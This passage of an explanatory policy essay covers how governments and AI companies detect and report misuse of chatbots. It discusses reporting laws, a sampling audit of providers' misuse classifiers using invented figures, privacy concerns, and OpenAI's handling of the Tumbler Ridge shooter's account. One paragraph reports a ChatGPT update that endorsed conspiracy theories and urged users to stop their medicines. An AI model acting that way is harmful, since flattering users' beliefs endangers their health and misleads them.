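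Illinois follows the same template but adds a yearly independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit checks whether a developer has complied with the law, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), so it need not measure misuse. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) says the law takes effect in January 2027, with many of its duties following in 2028.

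The Frontier Model Forum defends narrow reporting rules. It argues that officials might overlook serious cases if companies had to report every near miss and suspicious signal, and that companies would share less with each other if doing so could trigger a legal duty to report. The Forum's members have an interest in keeping the rules narrow because they would have to comply with them, but their concern about volume is reasonable given how many false alarms classifiers produce.

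A government doesn't need a report of every case to follow a trend. US health agencies want a report of each measles case, but they track ordinary influenza largely through weekly totals from sentinel clinics. The new AI laws, like measles reporting, cover individual cases, and they have no equivalent of the weekly influenza totals.

### Proposals for seeing more from outside

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) proposes that governments collect and link information on how many people and industries use a model, what they use it for, and what harm follows. Governments could start by requesting total traffic, traffic by region and industry, the purpose of requests, and how often models use tools. They could then use the traffic totals to turn incident counts into rates.

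Statistical agencies already collect similar data from businesses. The UK's Office for National Statistics receives pooled data from payment companies, and a 2017 law lets it require businesses to answer surveys. Stein and colleagues consider voluntary requests more flexible, but companies that cooperate may differ from those that don't. They also acknowledge that open-weight models on private hardware would be hard to cover.

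Another proposal, *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025), would let the public report bad experiences with a particular AI system to an organisation that looks for patterns. It is partly modelled on the US system for reporting health problems after vaccination. A single report proves little, but officials investigate if a problem is reported more often than expected after a particular vaccine. Myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, stood out this way after COVID-19 vaccination.

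Such reports can reveal problems nobody thought to test for. In April 2025, users complained online that an update to ChatGPT had made it endorse conspiracy theories and encourage people to stop taking their medicines. OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week. But a person who uses ChatGPT to write scams has no reason to complain, and the victims rarely know which model wrote the message. The proposal is therefore better suited to detecting harm to users than misuse by them.

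De Mello Barreto discusses a duty to keep records, based on the US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which made banks record customers' identities and transactions. The Supreme Court upheld that law in 1974, partly because the government still needed legal process to see the records. A similar rule for AI would preserve evidence that is lost under a zero-retention contract, but it would create a store of private conversations that thieves or officials might want.

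### An illustration: one audit of several providers

None of these proposals estimates how much misuse the companies' own classifiers miss. An independent auditor could estimate this by drawing random samples from several providers and applying the same definition of misuse to all of them. The following illustrative design uses invented numbers and measures attempted fraud, which is common enough to sample.

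1. The auditor writes a case definition, such as "the user seeks help to deceive a real person into handing over money or passwords". It includes examples that don't count, such as a scene in a novel or training for bank staff.
2. At the end of a week, each provider numbers all its conversations and sends the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, a short code that would change if anyone altered the list. Only then does the auditor choose random numbers, so a provider can't remove awkward conversations after learning which ones the auditor has picked. The auditor also compares the list's length with billing records.
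3. Software that the auditor has inspected removes names, addresses and other identifying details from the selected conversations.
4. Reviewers read the filtered text on the provider's own secure computers, without knowing whether a classifier flagged it. A second reviewer checks every apparent case. The auditor takes away only the counts.

| Provider | Conversations that week | Cases in a sample of 20,000 | Estimated rate | Estimated cases that week |
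|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 million | 60 | 0.30% | 300,000 |
| B | 40 million | 30 | 0.15% | 60,000 |
| C | 10 million | 120 | 0.60% | 60,000 |

The estimated total is 420,000 cases among 150 million conversations, or 0.28%. Simply combining the samples would give a higher rate, 0.35% (210 cases in 60,000), because provider C makes up a third of the sample but only a fifteenth of the traffic.

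Suppose A introduces a better safeguard and its rate halves to 0.15%. From its own figures, A would conclude that it had prevented 150,000 cases a week. But if the audit finds that C's rate has risen to 2.1% over the same period, C has gained 150,000 cases a week and the total has not changed. The fraudsters may have moved from A to C, which neither company could have established from its own logs.

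The second reviewer matters because fraud is rare. If reviewers wrongly counted one in 1,000 harmless conversations as fraud, they would add about 20 false cases to each sample, two-thirds of B's total. One person would need about two and a half years to read all 60,000 conversations at five minutes each. An AI model could read them first, and people could check every conversation it labels as fraud and a random selection of the rest.

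The audit would miss conversations that a provider doesn't keep and any use of models that people run themselves. It also couldn't reliably find rare attempts to build weapons. The filter removes the payment and contact details that would link an attacker's accounts at different companies, so companies would still need a channel like the Forum's to connect them.

### Privacy, trade secrets, competition and the state

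Filtering doesn't remove every private detail. In Anthropic's test of Clio, private information remained in about 1.5% of the summaries of single conversations. At that rate, auditors reading 60,000 filtered records would see private information in about 900 of them. Keeping the text on the provider's computers prevents most leaks, but the people in those records never agreed to let an auditor read them. The argument for the audit is that providers' staff already read some conversations for safety, and that auditors can use a fairly small sample to check whether this monitoring works.

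Companies may also object that traffic figures are trade secrets. Stein and colleagues accept that figures by region or industry could reveal business opportunities to competitors, though they think limited publication might also increase competition. An auditor could publish rates and a rounded total. If the total were exact and there were three providers, each could subtract its own cases and learn how many the other two had together. But Stein and colleagues also warn that when governments promise companies full confidentiality, commercial interests can conflict with public safety.

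Antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors because they might use it to fix prices or exclude rivals. The Frontier Model Forum says its system ensures compliance, and sharing a jailbreak has little to do with prices. A shared list of banned customers would be more troubling, since one company's mistake could shut an innocent person out of every leading model. Companies can reduce that risk by sharing the evidence, such as a suspicious prompt, and letting each company decide what to do. The audit avoids much of the antitrust problem because providers would deal only with the auditor.

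State surveillance is probably the most serious concern, because people tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell a bank. In the US, the Constitution restricts searches by the government more than searches by companies. According to de Mello Barreto, appeals courts have upheld the duty to report child abuse material because companies remain free not to search for it. A law requiring companies to search every conversation would be more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. Courts might also give chats more protection than bank records, as the Supreme Court did for phone location data in 2018.

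De Mello Barreto suggests several safeguards, including scanning only for specified catastrophic dangers, deleting data after a fixed period, banning police from using it for other purposes, and prohibiting companies from sending unflagged conversations in bulk. The last is sensible, but somebody still has to examine a few unflagged conversations to find out what the scan misses. An independent auditor could do this and tell the government only how often the scan misses something. But a later government might change the law and demand the conversations too, much as critics of wastewater testing fear that officials will find new uses for old samples.

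### From a signal to a response

Officials responded to the poliovirus in London's sewage by offering a vaccine dose to a whole age group, which didn't require anyone to decide what a particular person intended. If the alarm had been false, many children would have received a dose they didn't need.

AI providers can also respond across their whole user population, for example by changing the model or its classifiers when they discover a new jailbreak. A mistaken change will cause unnecessary refusals, but nobody is accused. A ban applies to one user and, if mistaken, can lock an innocent person out of their work, while a police report may bring officers to someone's home.

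OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company chooses between these responses when a user may be planning violence. Automated systems flag an account, and trained staff review the conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case to investigators, who assess the risk using structured criteria. OpenAI tells the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Users can appeal against a ban.

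### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two family members at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school. *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (Turki, 2026) reports that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier but had not told the police.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI vice president O'Leary (2026) explained the company's decision to ban a user's account but not report it to the police. An automated system had detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered both actions. They found no "credible and imminent planning" and chose only the ban. According to The Decoder, about a dozen employees had discussed alerting the police about the user's descriptions of gun violence, and management decided against it.

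OpenAI had already found the account, so a more sensitive classifier would not have helped at this stage. The outcome depended on the company's threshold for action. OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a weapon or a date. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the same account under the new rules.

It is harder to say whether the original rule was unreasonable, because that depends on how many other accounts looked equally worrying and led to nothing. Suppose a looser rule refers 1,000 users a year to the police, and only one of them would otherwise have carried out an attack. Looking into all 1,000 may be worthwhile if officers visit carefully and offer help, but much less so if they arrest people or put them on a watchlist. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said OpenAI had had an opportunity to prevent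 the shooting. A report to the police might have prevented it, but no one can know what they would have done with it eight months before the attack.

After the police named the attacker, OpenAI discovered a second ChatGPT account, which its system for recognising banned users had missed. A ban can make misuse harder to monitor, because the user may return under another name or move to another company. A vaccination campaign doesn't interfere with sewage testing in this way, so officials can watch whether the virus disappears.

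The current arrangements for sharing and reporting would probably not have led to a warning either. The Forum's agreement covers threats to models and dangerous capabilities, not a user who describes shooting people. California's threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and the EU's duty begins only after an incident. US law lets companies tell the police about an emergency, but as de Mello Barreto describes it, the provider must reasonably believe there is an immediate danger of death or serious injury, which is close to OpenAI's original threshold. Lawmakers who want earlier warnings may therefore need to expand both what companies are allowed to disclose and what they are required to disclose.

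OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April. In September, British Columbia sued the company in California for failing to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). Canada's federal government had already introduced a bill that would require chatbot companies to have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence (The Canadian Press, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*, 2026). An AI safety advocate told the news agency that the bill's effect would depend on the details. After further media reports about the attacker's use of ChatGPT, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn (The Canadian Press, *Parliament to address AI safety*, 2026).

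If Canada makes such warnings compulsory, it will have to specify which cases to report, how quickly and to whom, as disease-reporting laws already do. It will also need people who can respond. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a duty to report doesn't by itself create the capacity to act. Health departments have staff who trace contacts and arrange treatment, but a local police force may have no one trained to judge whether someone's conversation with a chatbot describes a fantasy or a real plan.
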